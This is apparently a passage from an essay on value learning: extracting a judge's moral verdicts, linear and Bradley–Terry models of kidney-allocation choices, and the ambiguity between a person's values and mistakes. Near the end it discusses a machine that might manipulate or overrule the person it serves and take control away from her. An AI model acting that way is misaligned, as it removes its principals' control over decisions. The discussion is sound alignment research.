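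An extraction method needs a rule for choosing between functions, partly because many functions can fit the same verdicts. Suppose cases differ only in ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible cases, and the judge has given verdicts on 1,000 of them. Each of the other 24 could go either way, so 2^24 functions, or nearly 17 million, fit everything she has said. Rawls's rule was to prefer fewer principles, other things being equal, and he pointed out that nothing is gained by having a separate principle for each case. When a designer trains a network, its structure and the training procedure determine which function is chosen, often without his knowing which functions they favour. This still counts as a rule, because someone else could use the same structure and procedure.

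A designer can meet the condition on errors by counting none of the judge's verdicts as mistakes and trying to predict whatever she would say, even when drunk. If he wants to leave her mistakes out, he needs a way to identify them. Rawls suggested showing people a principle that conflicts with some of their verdicts and seeing which of those verdicts they give up. For example, people often blame someone for a trait he could not have changed by choice, but withdraw the blame once they notice that they also think such blame unfair. This method has the advantage of leaving the decision to the judge, but the result may depend on which principles the designer shows her and in what order.

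A system that covered only cases the judge had already decided would be a record of her judgement. Rawls compared a principle's ability to settle new cases to a scientific theory's ability to predict unknown facts. If the judge could not decide a case, the accurate output is "no verdict" rather than "forbidden" or "permitted".

Without the independence condition, a designer could meet the others with a definition that is true but useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives the example that a shape is circular if and only if a perfect tracker of circularity, in perfect conditions for tracking it, would believe it was circular. Similarly, a designer might tell a machine to follow the judge's verdicts in whatever conditions make her judge correctly, but only someone who already knew the correct verdicts could identify those conditions. Philip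 Pettit's *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005) requires that, when a definition refers to people's responses, the conditions can be specified independently. The condition that the judge has had a night's sleep and has all the facts in front of her would meet this requirement.

A designer can also do part of the judging himself when he describes the cases, as Guarini did by stating the agent's motive. But the independence condition doesn't rule out every moral decision by the designer, who has already made one by choosing whose judgement to extract.

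A designer can test the machine by withholding some of the judge's verdicts from it and comparing them with its own. Suppose it matches 170 of 200. The designer must have decided beforehand what counts as a mistake by the judge, because if he could attribute the other 30 to her afterwards, no result could count against him. The 85% score also needs a baseline. If the judge permits 85% of the acts in those stories, a machine that always answered "permitted" would do equally well. And if she often contradicts herself when she judges the same stories again a month later, some of the 30 misses may be due to her inconsistency rather than a fault in the machine.

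### Four test cases

A designer could get some access to the judge's moral judgement from a table of her past verdicts, a telephone call to her, a system that reaches the same verdicts by a different process, or an exact copy of her.

| Condition | Table of past verdicts | Telephone call | Mimic | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Choice | Not met | Nothing to choose | Met by its training | Nothing to choose |
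| Errors | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| New cases | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
| Independence | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Failure | Met | Not met | Met | Met |

The table of verdicts fails at the first new story. A designer might repair it by having the machine look up the most similar story on record, but its verdict would then depend on how it measures similarity. Ned's and Oscar's stories are almost word for word the same, so a measure that counted shared words would give Oscar the verdict recorded for Ned.

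The telephone call provides verdicts on new cases, but only because the judge supplies the moral knowledge each time. It also can't be wrong about her, because her answer on the phone is the standard. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a program that lies between a call and an extraction. The program sends a random 1% of questions to its author and predicts what he would have said about the other 99%. Only the predicting part would be an extraction. Over 10,000 questions, the program would make about 100 calls, and if the designer had it record a prediction before each one, the calls would also test its predictions.

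The mimic might use the procedure that leaves the man out of the scene, which matches the judge's verdicts on Ned and Oscar but not on the boulder case. A designer could discover the mismatch from the boulder case alone, if he thought of it. If he only wants the machine to do what she would permit, a mimic that computes her whole function by a different algorithm would be enough. If he also wants its verdicts to change as hers would, he has to include cases in which she has just heard an argument, such as one against the doctrine of double effect.

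An exact copy of the judge would use the same procedure she does, so nobody would need to work out what it is. The designer could test the copy by giving both of them the same new story, though he would have to do so before their different experiences made them disagree. But the copy would also skim long stories when tired, as she does. If the designer wanted her judgement without her lapses, he would still have to work out which procedure she uses.

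### Proposals that leave the hard part to something else

Some critics within AI safety complain that many proposals assume powerful functions that do the hard part, without explaining how they work. One assumed function turns a researcher's brain into a working model, and another gets the model to work out what people value. A commenter on Christiano's post *Formalizing value extrapolation* compared the approach to tackling global warming by building a city on the moon and giving the city the job. The critics think that deriving a machine's goals from people requires finding out how people actually choose, then working out how to idealise that procedure by its own standards, and only then building the machine. The proposals they criticise skip the first two steps. The critics argue that someone building a machine to serve a tiny worm's interests would begin by studying how the worm makes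 decisions, and that people are harder to study but not different in principle.

*Unbounded analysis*, an article on method in AI safety, illustrates this kind of gap with an imaginary chess programmer. He writes the code that displays the board and accepts moves, but uses random numbers where the program needs "the ideal goodness of a move". When he tries to replace them, he finds that he doesn't know what to put there, because the phrase stood for something he did not understand. "The judge's values, corrected for error" could have the same problem.

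The reply, also in the same article, is that an idealised definition can be precise before anyone can compute it. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside it. But he also argued that no arrangement of gears could ever play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly by searching through every legal continuation of the game. The search is finite, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too long for any real computer. Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what the machine had to do, although it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

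On this view, a proposal is precise if someone could write the whole program for an imaginary computer of unlimited power, without relying on a function that nobody knows how to write. Ku's specification for reading values from a causal model of a brain is meant to be precise in this way. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) also gives a definition meant to be precise in this way, and offers it as a goal but not as an adequate solution.

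A definition that passes this test can meet the conditions on data, choice and errors, because a program can't run unless its author has decided what data it takes, which candidate it returns and how it treats each verdict. Those decisions may be bad, but they are visible. Critics can also check each line for a step that needs moral knowledge, so the definition can meet the independence condition too.

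The definition only half meets the condition on new cases, since it may determine what the judge would say without giving anyone a way to find out. Defenders answer that a machine needn't run the program, because it can reason about the likely result. But a commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out that a precise definition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the definition includes a recording of the judge's brain, and someone replaces the recording with its cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the recording but practically impossible to reverse. The definition is as precise as before, because an unlimited computer could recover the recording by trying every possibility, but a real machine could learn nothing from the hash about what she would forbid. Another commenter replied that the machine could use the models people have of one another, or simply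 ask them. But if it has to ask, the designer is relying on the telephone again.

The reply also doesn't meet the ordinary failure condition, because nobody can run the definition and compare the results with the judge's verdicts. Someone could still refute the definition by showing that it leads to absurd conclusions, and Christiano sees one advantage of precision as letting people state such objections concretely. But this is a weaker check than finding a wrong prediction. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, which discusses Christiano's design among others, warns that it is hard to test or debug something one doesn't understand.

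Chess may also be an unusually favourable example, since programs that beat champions still search ahead, as Shannon's did. One can sort 20 numbered cards by trying every possible order until the cards are in sequence. This method is precise, but there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders to try, and it gives little idea of how to sort cards in practice. A definition that relies on simulating the judge to get her answer could be just as unhelpful to someone trying to learn how she tells Ned from Oscar.

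## Learning the procedure from a person's verdicts

A designer who wanted to copy the judge could collect a few hundred of her verdicts and fit a program to them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces this idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who suggested using weighted sums to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists later built such models of many kinds of expert and found that a model often did the job better than the expert it was based on.

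### Models of expert judges

A *linear model* multiplies each piece of information about a case by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, built one for each of 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, based on 11 personality-test scores per patient. Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then checked the psychologists and their models against those diagnoses, which were either psychosis or neurosis.

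The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologist they were built from. When Goldberg built the models from ratings of only 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, they still did better than the psychologists 79% of the time.

According to Goldberg, a model that learned only from a person's judgements can beat that person because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate a set of scores differently than he did last week. These errors go in both directions, so they mostly cancel out when a computer fits weights to hundreds of ratings. The model then applies those weights the same way every time.

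The model also loses something, because a weighted sum can't capture an insight such as that two scores matter only in combination. Goldberg used a formula that shows both effects:

psychologist's accuracy = *G* × *E* × *J* + *C* × √(1 − *E*²) × √(1 − *J*²)

model's accuracy = *G* × *E*

Here *E* is the accuracy of the best possible weights, *G* is how closely the psychologist's weights agree with those in the scores they produce, and *J* is how well the model predicts the psychologist. *C* measures any valid insight that the weights miss. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *E* was 0.46, *J* was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The psychologist keeps only 77% of that, or 0.24, and gets back about 0.05 from insight. (The total of 0.29 differs slightly from 0.28 because the formula uses averages over the 29 psychologists.)

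This might suggest that a model extracts an expert's true priorities from their erratic behaviour. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested that idea on Goldberg's data and four other datasets. They kept only the direction of each weight, so that good grades always counted in a student's favour, and chose its size at random. They did this 10,000 times for each dataset, and also tried giving every piece of information the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

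| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

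Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights did better in all five cases. So the models' success doesn't show that they had captured anyone's priorities, because weighing each factor consistently and in the right direction may be enough to beat most experts.

Weights matter so little here because quite different weights produce similar scores. Dawes points out that if one person counts the first of two unrelated factors twice as much as the second, and another person does the reverse, their scores will still have a correlation of 0.80. That may be close enough for predicting grades. But if both factors follow a bell curve, the two people will disagree about which of two cases scores higher roughly one time in five, which matters to a designer who wants one person's priorities and not the other's.

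Researchers could discover this only because they had the diagnoses and grades. Goldberg meant his method for situations in which the outcome is unknown, such as a suicide-prevention centre that rarely learns what happened to its callers. He argued that if models beat experts where researchers can check, they probably also do so where researchers can't. That is reasonable for the centre, because each caller either attempts suicide or doesn't, even if the centre never finds out. But no later event will settle whether Ned may throw the switch. A model of the judge would be more consistent than she is, but nobody could show that it was more often right by checking its verdicts against outcomes.

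Her own settled opinion could serve as a partial substitute. A researcher could ask her about the same case ten times, treat her most frequent answer as the correct one, and see whether the model gives that answer more reliably than she does. This would count her occasional lapses as errors, but not a mistake she makes every time. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception, a model of them will reproduce it.

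### Weights from pairs of cases

Researchers who want to learn people's moral priorities usually ask them to choose between two options, a method called *pairwise elicitation*. Much of the recent work on it concerns how to allocate kidneys, because there are too few for all the patients who need one.

First, the researcher chooses the features that will describe each patient. In one study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), these were the decades of life the patient would gain, the number of dependent children, the number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and the number of serious crimes committed. Then the researcher shows a participant many pairs of made-up patients and asks which patient in each pair should get the one available kidney.

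Finally, a computer fits weights to the answers. It assumes that the participant gives each patient a score, which is the weighted sum of the features, and usually chooses the patient with the higher score. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after two statisticians, the chance of choosing patient A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

The computer looks for the weights that make the participant's choices most probable. For example, if one of two otherwise identical patients would gain an extra decade of life, and the participant chooses that patient 73% of the time, the weight for a decade is about 1.

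Suppose the computer has fitted the weights below to the judge's choices, and two new patients need a kidney.

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of life gained | +1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dependent children | +0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | −0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Serious crimes | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **1.8** | **1.3** |

A's score is 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8, and B's is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3. The difference is 0.5, so the chance that she chooses A is 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.5), or about 62%. The model therefore predicts A, but it also predicts she would choose B about 38% of the time if someone asked her repeatedly.

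If every weight were ten times as large, A would still come first, but the chance of her choosing A would be over 99%. The ratios between the weights therefore represent her priorities, and the overall size of the weights represents how consistently she follows those priorities.

The first step, choosing the features, limits which verdicts a model can learn. Suppose a designer describes trolley cases by how many people the act saves, how many it kills, and whether the agent touches the victim. Ned's case and Oscar's then have the same description, because in both the act saves five people and kills one, and the agent doesn't touch the victim. A model that uses only these features must give both cases the same verdict, however many of the judge's answers it learns from. To separate them, the designer has to include a feature for whether the victim is harmed as a means of saving the others.

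Dawes thinks that people will always have to choose which features a model uses. On his account, experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each sample, and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that used the features they had recorded did. Such a model is therefore most useful for combining the features that people have chosen.

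### Whether people repeat their answers

Pairwise elicitation usually takes place in a single sitting, on the assumption that people would give the same answers on another day. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers ran two studies with different lists of features, and analysed only the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in one study and 52 in the other.

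When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, individuals gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. They were less consistent on the hard pairs. In one of the hard pairs in the second study, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Across all the answers, 53% favoured the first patient, and individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. The figures for the other two hard pairs were similar. Only five of the 52 people never changed their minds about any of the six pairs.

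Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. On the hard pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer than when they gave it. On the pair above, for example, they took 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. They were also less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study of trolley cases, in which 8–20% of people changed their verdict on whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

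These figures limit how accurately any model can predict a person's answers. If someone gives her usual answer to a hard case 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be right 86% of the time. It can't do better unless it also accounts for what makes her waver. A designer needs hard cases most, because easy ones reveal little about the person's exact weights. If one patient is ahead on every count, almost any sensible weights would favour giving that patient the kidney.

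The researchers also compared whole models. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then used it to predict which patient the person would choose in every possible pair (5.76 million pairs in the second study). Two models of the same person gave the same answer for about 80% of the pairs, compared with about 74% for models of different people. By this measure, people may seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

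But that comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. The models of different people each used a person's answers from all sessions, whereas the models of the same person each used only one session, and models fitted to less data vary more. To measure this effect, the researchers invented a participant who always applied the same list of rules. Models fitted to different sessions of this participant agreed only about 88% of the time. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could come from having too few answers. The remaining seven to nine percentage points would then come from the person's own inconsistency.

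Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided between sessions. It could also arise if people kept the same priorities but wavered on close calls, since the invented participant never wavered. If the judge merely wavers, asking her more questions will help, but if her priorities change, a designer has to decide which day's priorities to copy.

Some of the wavering may not be a fault. A person who consistently thinks two patients have equally strong claims might still choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The survey made people choose, so it could not record that they thought the claims were equal. A model trained on forced choices will output a verdict even on cases where the judge has none.

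### What the weights leave out

Even someone whose answers never changed might not decide by adding up points. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. The interviewers asked which features should count, then had each person choose one patient from each of three pairs and explain the choices. Two of the pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers.

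Half of the participants used a threshold or some other nonlinear rule. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, reasoning that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Some ignored time on the waiting list until it reached five years, having heard at the start that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two others considered a patient's children only if the children, or the patient, were young. One looked first at the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependants only if the numbers of years were close.

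The worked example shows how such a rule can make a model predict wrongly. Suppose the judge adds 0.8 to a patient's score for having any children, and nothing more for a second child. The straight line that best fits 0, 0.8 and 0.8 rises by 0.4 per child, which is the weight in the table. Now suppose she has to choose between two patients who differ only in that the first has two children and had two drinks a day, while the second has one child and did not drink. The model adds 0.4 to the first patient's score for the extra child and subtracts 0.2 for the drinks, so it predicts that she will choose the first. But she adds nothing for the extra child, so she will tend to choose the second.

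People also disagreed about whether some features should count at all. Some thought criminal records were relevant, and others thought it unfair to use them. This is a problem for Dawes's shortcut of weighting every factor equally, which works only if one knows whether each factor counts for or against. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview, which a fixed set of weights can't represent. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life.

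These findings depend on people's accounts of their own reasoning, and the experiments on Evan and Dennis and on choice blindness give good reason to distrust such accounts. The kidney interviews may be more reliable because the screen listed the relevant features, whereas nobody tells people that Ned uses the man as a means. But a participant who says she uses a threshold may have thought of it only when the interviewer asked. A better test is whether a model with thresholds predicts her choices more accurately than one without.

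Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that allow for such rules. The computer first learns how a particular person treats each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold, or giving less credit for each additional year. How the person treats one feature can depend on another. A fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry then combines the results into a choice. On kidney decisions, these models matched or exceeded the accuracy of earlier ones. Where the accuracy is only equal, a designer needs another reason to prefer them, such as their being easier for the judge to check.

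The models also rest on assumptions about what a reasonable decision looks like. One is that the order in which someone sees two patients should not affect her choice. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are partly about how people ought to decide. But order does affect people's moral judgements, as it did for the philosophers who saw the switch case first. A model that cannot represent this effect treats it as noise, so whoever chose the model has already decided that the effect is an error.

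### From many people's verdicts to one person's

Collecting verdicts from many people is easier than collecting hundreds from one. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid harming someone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that the site gathered decisions from 230 countries and territories. People generally preferred to save more lives and to put humans before animals, but other preferences differed between individuals and between three large groups of countries. Other researchers then trained models on these answers to predict the choices of individuals and groups.

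In Goldberg's study, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. Fitting a model to that average did not improve it, since averaging had already removed most of the random error. But each patient had a diagnosis that all the psychologists were trying to identify. When people disagree about who should get a kidney, they may hold different moral views, and averaging would remove those differences along with the noise. On the hard pair described above, the 53% majority looks like general indecision, although most individuals had a fairly firm preference.

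Language models can read a story as it stands, without a list of features. ETHICS, a set of test questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, measured how well the models of the time could predict ordinary people's moral judgements, with some promising results. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi, a model first released in 2021, on 1.75 million judgements, mostly from educated Americans paid to give them. According to the survey, Delphi handled small changes in context better than the models in the ETHICS study, and many people found its answers intuitive.

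Such a model might separate Ned from Oscar without anyone telling it about means and side effects. But it learned from a crowd's verdicts, so it could not have copied any one person's procedure. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that language models' moral judgements also change with the language and framing of the question. A designer who asks a model what the judge would say therefore needs evidence that the answer reflects the judge and not the wording of the request.

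*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) sets out a test that could provide such evidence, using data from 132 people who each made 40 kidney decisions. A language model is given 20 of a person's decisions and predicts the other 20 as if it were that person. It also makes predictions without any of the person's decisions, to measure how much they improve its predictions. For comparison, two simpler programs, a decision tree and a small neural network, learn from the same 20 decisions.

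The predictions made without examples are important to this test. If models of two different people agree on about three-quarters of kidney decisions, as they did in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, a program could probably predict many of the judge's choices from someone else's. A score of 75% might therefore show nothing about whether it had learned her priorities.

A similar problem arises in *SOLAR* (2025), which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict the moral verdicts of individual Reddit users. The program retrieves material about the user's outlook and gives it to the model along with the situation. Two of the users judged situations "unacceptable" less than 8% of the time. Because the verdicts were so unbalanced, the researchers used macro F1, which scores each verdict separately and averages the two scores. A program that always answered "acceptable" would get less than 0.5 out of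 a possible 1.

Reddit users' situations vary more than kidney patients do, so they are a better test of whether a model can predict a person's verdicts on new kinds of case. The 20 kidney decisions that a model has to predict are new only in that they combine the same features in different amounts. A more demanding test would give the model the judge's kidney decisions and have it predict her verdict on Ned. It would focus on cases in which she disagrees with most people, because in the others the model could be right just by giving the usual answer. A model that predicts familiar kinds of decision well might still fail that test.

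### What researchers mean by "values"

Chatbot developers use much the same method as the kidney researchers, on a larger scale. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and often use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into scores. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Researchers often describe the resulting chatbot as aligned with human values.

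Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined what that phrase means in practice. They read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024, and two of the researchers classified each paper. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 91% did not specify whose values they referred to, and 53% treated values as unchanging.

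The exact figures are uncertain. Two readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but much of that agreement could be chance, as the kappa was only 0.22. The researchers also found the papers by looking at what cited four well-known papers about training on human feedback, so unsurprisingly many relied on preferences. But even if the true share of papers that fail to define values were well below 79%, it would still be a serious gap in work that claims to align machines with values.

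A few papers are more careful. Smart and colleagues quote one by OpenAI researchers, who trained the language model GPT-3 on human feedback and wrote that this matched it to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The judge would want to know whose preferences such a system had learned before trusting it to decide as she would. Her preferences between two chatbot answers might also reflect many things besides her moral views, such as a liking for short answers.

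### Which conditions this route meets

Learning from verdicts meets the failure condition best. A designer can test the model on answers from the person that were not used to fit it. The kidney studies indicate that it should predict her answers clearly better than a model of somebody else does, but can't be expected to match them much more often than her own earlier answers do. The condition on data is also easy to meet, provided the designer states which questions she answered and how many times. The type of model and the fitting procedure supply the rule for choosing among candidates, though two reasonable designers might choose different types and get different verdicts.

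The method meets the condition on new cases within the range of cases it has learned from. Outside that range, a kidney model can't take Ned's story as an input. A language model will give an answer to almost any story, but the answer may reflect the views of the people whose writing it learned from rather than the judge's.

How much the designer must already know about the person's moral judgement depends on how he describes the cases. If he has to list the morally important features, he needs part of the knowledge he hoped to extract. He could make a long list and let the computer find out which features matter, but the list must still include the right ones. A language model avoids this problem by reading the original story instead of a list of features.

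The condition on errors is the hardest for this method to meet. Fitting a model to many verdicts averages out some of the judge's random variation, but the model still reproduces any mistake she makes regularly. More verdicts would improve the model's predictions but would not show which verdicts were mistakes, and even perfect predictions would not establish what she values.

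## Telling a person's values from their mistakes

A designer who could predict every verdict the judge would give might still not want a machine to repeat them all. The judge skims long stories, and she may believe that a man's body can't stop a train. The designer would like to keep the judge's values and leave out her errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that he cannot separate the two using her behaviour alone. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not help.

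### One set of verdicts, several explanations

Their subject is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer observes what someone does and works out which reward function would explain it. They describe the person in three parts:

- **Policy (π):** what the person does in every situation they could meet.
- **Reward function (*R*):** a score for each action in each situation.
- **Planner (*p*):** whatever turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases.

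A planner *p* and a reward function *R* explain a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. For the judge, the situations are stories and the actions are the verdicts "forbidden" and "permitted".

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so no further verdict could surprise him. They show that every reward function still fits that policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy anyway.

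They also construct three explanations that fit any policy. In the first, the person is perfectly rational, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever they would do and 0 to everything else. In the second, the person always chooses the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever they would do and 0 to everything else. In the third, every reward is 0, and the person acts as they do regardless of reward.

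The judge's verdicts on Ned and Oscar allow similar explanations. Suppose forbidding an act scores 0 and permitting it scores 4, the net number of lives saved (five minus one). If she also minds using people as a means, permitting Ned's act loses 6 points.

| Explanation | Score for permitting Ned | Score for permitting Oscar | How she reaches verdicts | What a machine maximising the score would do |
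|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about lives and about using people | −2 | 4 | Permits if the score is above zero | Forbid Ned, permit Oscar |
| She cares only about lives | 4 | 4 | The same, but she errs when hitting someone is the means | Permit both |
| She is systematically perverse | 2 | −4 | Permits if the score is below zero | Permit Ned, forbid Oscar |
| She cares about nothing | 0 | 0 | Forbids Ned and permits Oscar out of habit | Either, since all scores are equal |

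On every row she forbids Ned's act and permits Oscar's, but the machines in the last column behave differently.

Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a rational person does, so an observer can't tell the doubled rewards from the originals. This is harmless, because both rank the person's options in the same order. An observer may also have seen the person in too few situations, but can fix this by watching them in more. The ambiguity between values and mistakes remains even after the observer has seen what the person does in every situation.

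A machine that infers the wrong values can do very badly by the person's real ones. A policy's *regret* under a reward function is how much less it scores than the best policy would. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret. In a single choice between two acts that can each score anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't guarantee less without further assumptions.

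A designer can still copy the judge's verdicts, since every explanation predicts the same ones. The ambiguity matters when the designer wants a machine to depart from those verdicts, either to correct the judge's errors or to act in circumstances too complicated for her to judge.

The Bradley–Terry model of kidney decisions already assumes that the planner errs only at random. But people also err systematically, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, so such a model will count a mistake that someone makes every time as something they value.

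### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Scientists also meet rival theories that no observation could tell apart. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists would reject it by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are preferable. The theory that a judge is perverse and always picks what she values least seems similar, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out too.

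To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that explain a policy can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
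2. Each of the three explanations that fit any policy consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Any explanation turns into its perverse opposite if one reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse it back. This also takes very little code, so a person's values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.
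4. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include information that is not in the policy.

The fourth step concerns how much a person's choices depart from what they want. In one experiment, the prices people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect known as anchoring. Anchoring seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of someone's values would have to specify how far each price they offered was from what the item was worth to them. In the judge's case, it would have to specify which of her verdicts are mistakes and how bad each one is.

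People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An account of a person's values would therefore partly reflect the culture and history of whoever drew it up.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this step a conjecture. It could fail if the judge had very simple values and a single blind spot. But the third step does not depend on it. Even if her real values were as simple as any explanation could be, their opposite would be about as simple, so the razor would give no way to choose between them.

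The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Taking a program's running time into account does not help either. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated. This excludes the three simple explanations but still allows mixtures of them, such as one in which a person acts from habit in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the rest.

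A designer needs to know which row of the table gives the judge's values, because he would build a different machine for each row. Physicists don't have this problem with the angels, since engineers who believed in them would still build the same satellites.

### What a designer has to assume

People nevertheless infer one another's values every day, and often agree about them. A man who sees a friend miss a train doesn't normally conclude that the friend wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People could not have learned these assumptions by observing behaviour, because the same observations fit other assumptions equally well. The hope is that a few such assumptions and plenty of data would let a machine infer people's values too.

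Assumptions that seem similar can lead to very different results. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a man who drinks a lot of coffee because he can't wake up without it. A machine might reasonably infer that he would rather drink less. But it might also infer that people who have never taken heroin are making a mistake, since after trying it they would behave as though they wanted it. Most people accept the first inference and reject the second, but a record of behaviour isn't enough to justify the difference.

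It is easy to exclude the strangest explanations of the judge's verdicts, because hardly anyone would object to assuming that she has values and generally tries to act on them. Choosing between the first two rows of the table is much harder. Philosophers who accept the principle of double effect would say that she judges Ned correctly, while those who think that only the number of lives matters would say that she has a blind spot. A designer who held the second view could sincerely claim to have corrected her mistake, but she might think that he had removed one of her values.

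An obvious solution is to let her decide. If she is rested, knows the facts and still says that her verdict on Ned was a mistake, the designer treats it as one. Relying on her assessment is also a normative assumption, though a respectful one. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it is enough, because people's assessments of their own values and rationality can change with the order of the questions or with what they have just heard. The designer would have to decide which of her assessments to use.

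He also needs to be careful about what the machine does with its conclusions. A machine that inferred that the judge cared only about lives might try to help her by talking her out of her verdict on Ned or by overruling her. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

Some researchers reject the idea that a person has a reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises approaches that treat preferences as basic, including the assumption that people approximately maximise something a reward function could represent. If that assumption is false, none of the rows in the table describes the judge. But a designer who wanted to leave out her mistakes would still have to identify them, so he would face much the same problem in different terms.

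### Whether the brain could settle it

The theorem concerns only behaviour, and a brain contains much more information than behaviour does. One could reply that a designer should examine the judge's brain to see which explanation is true.

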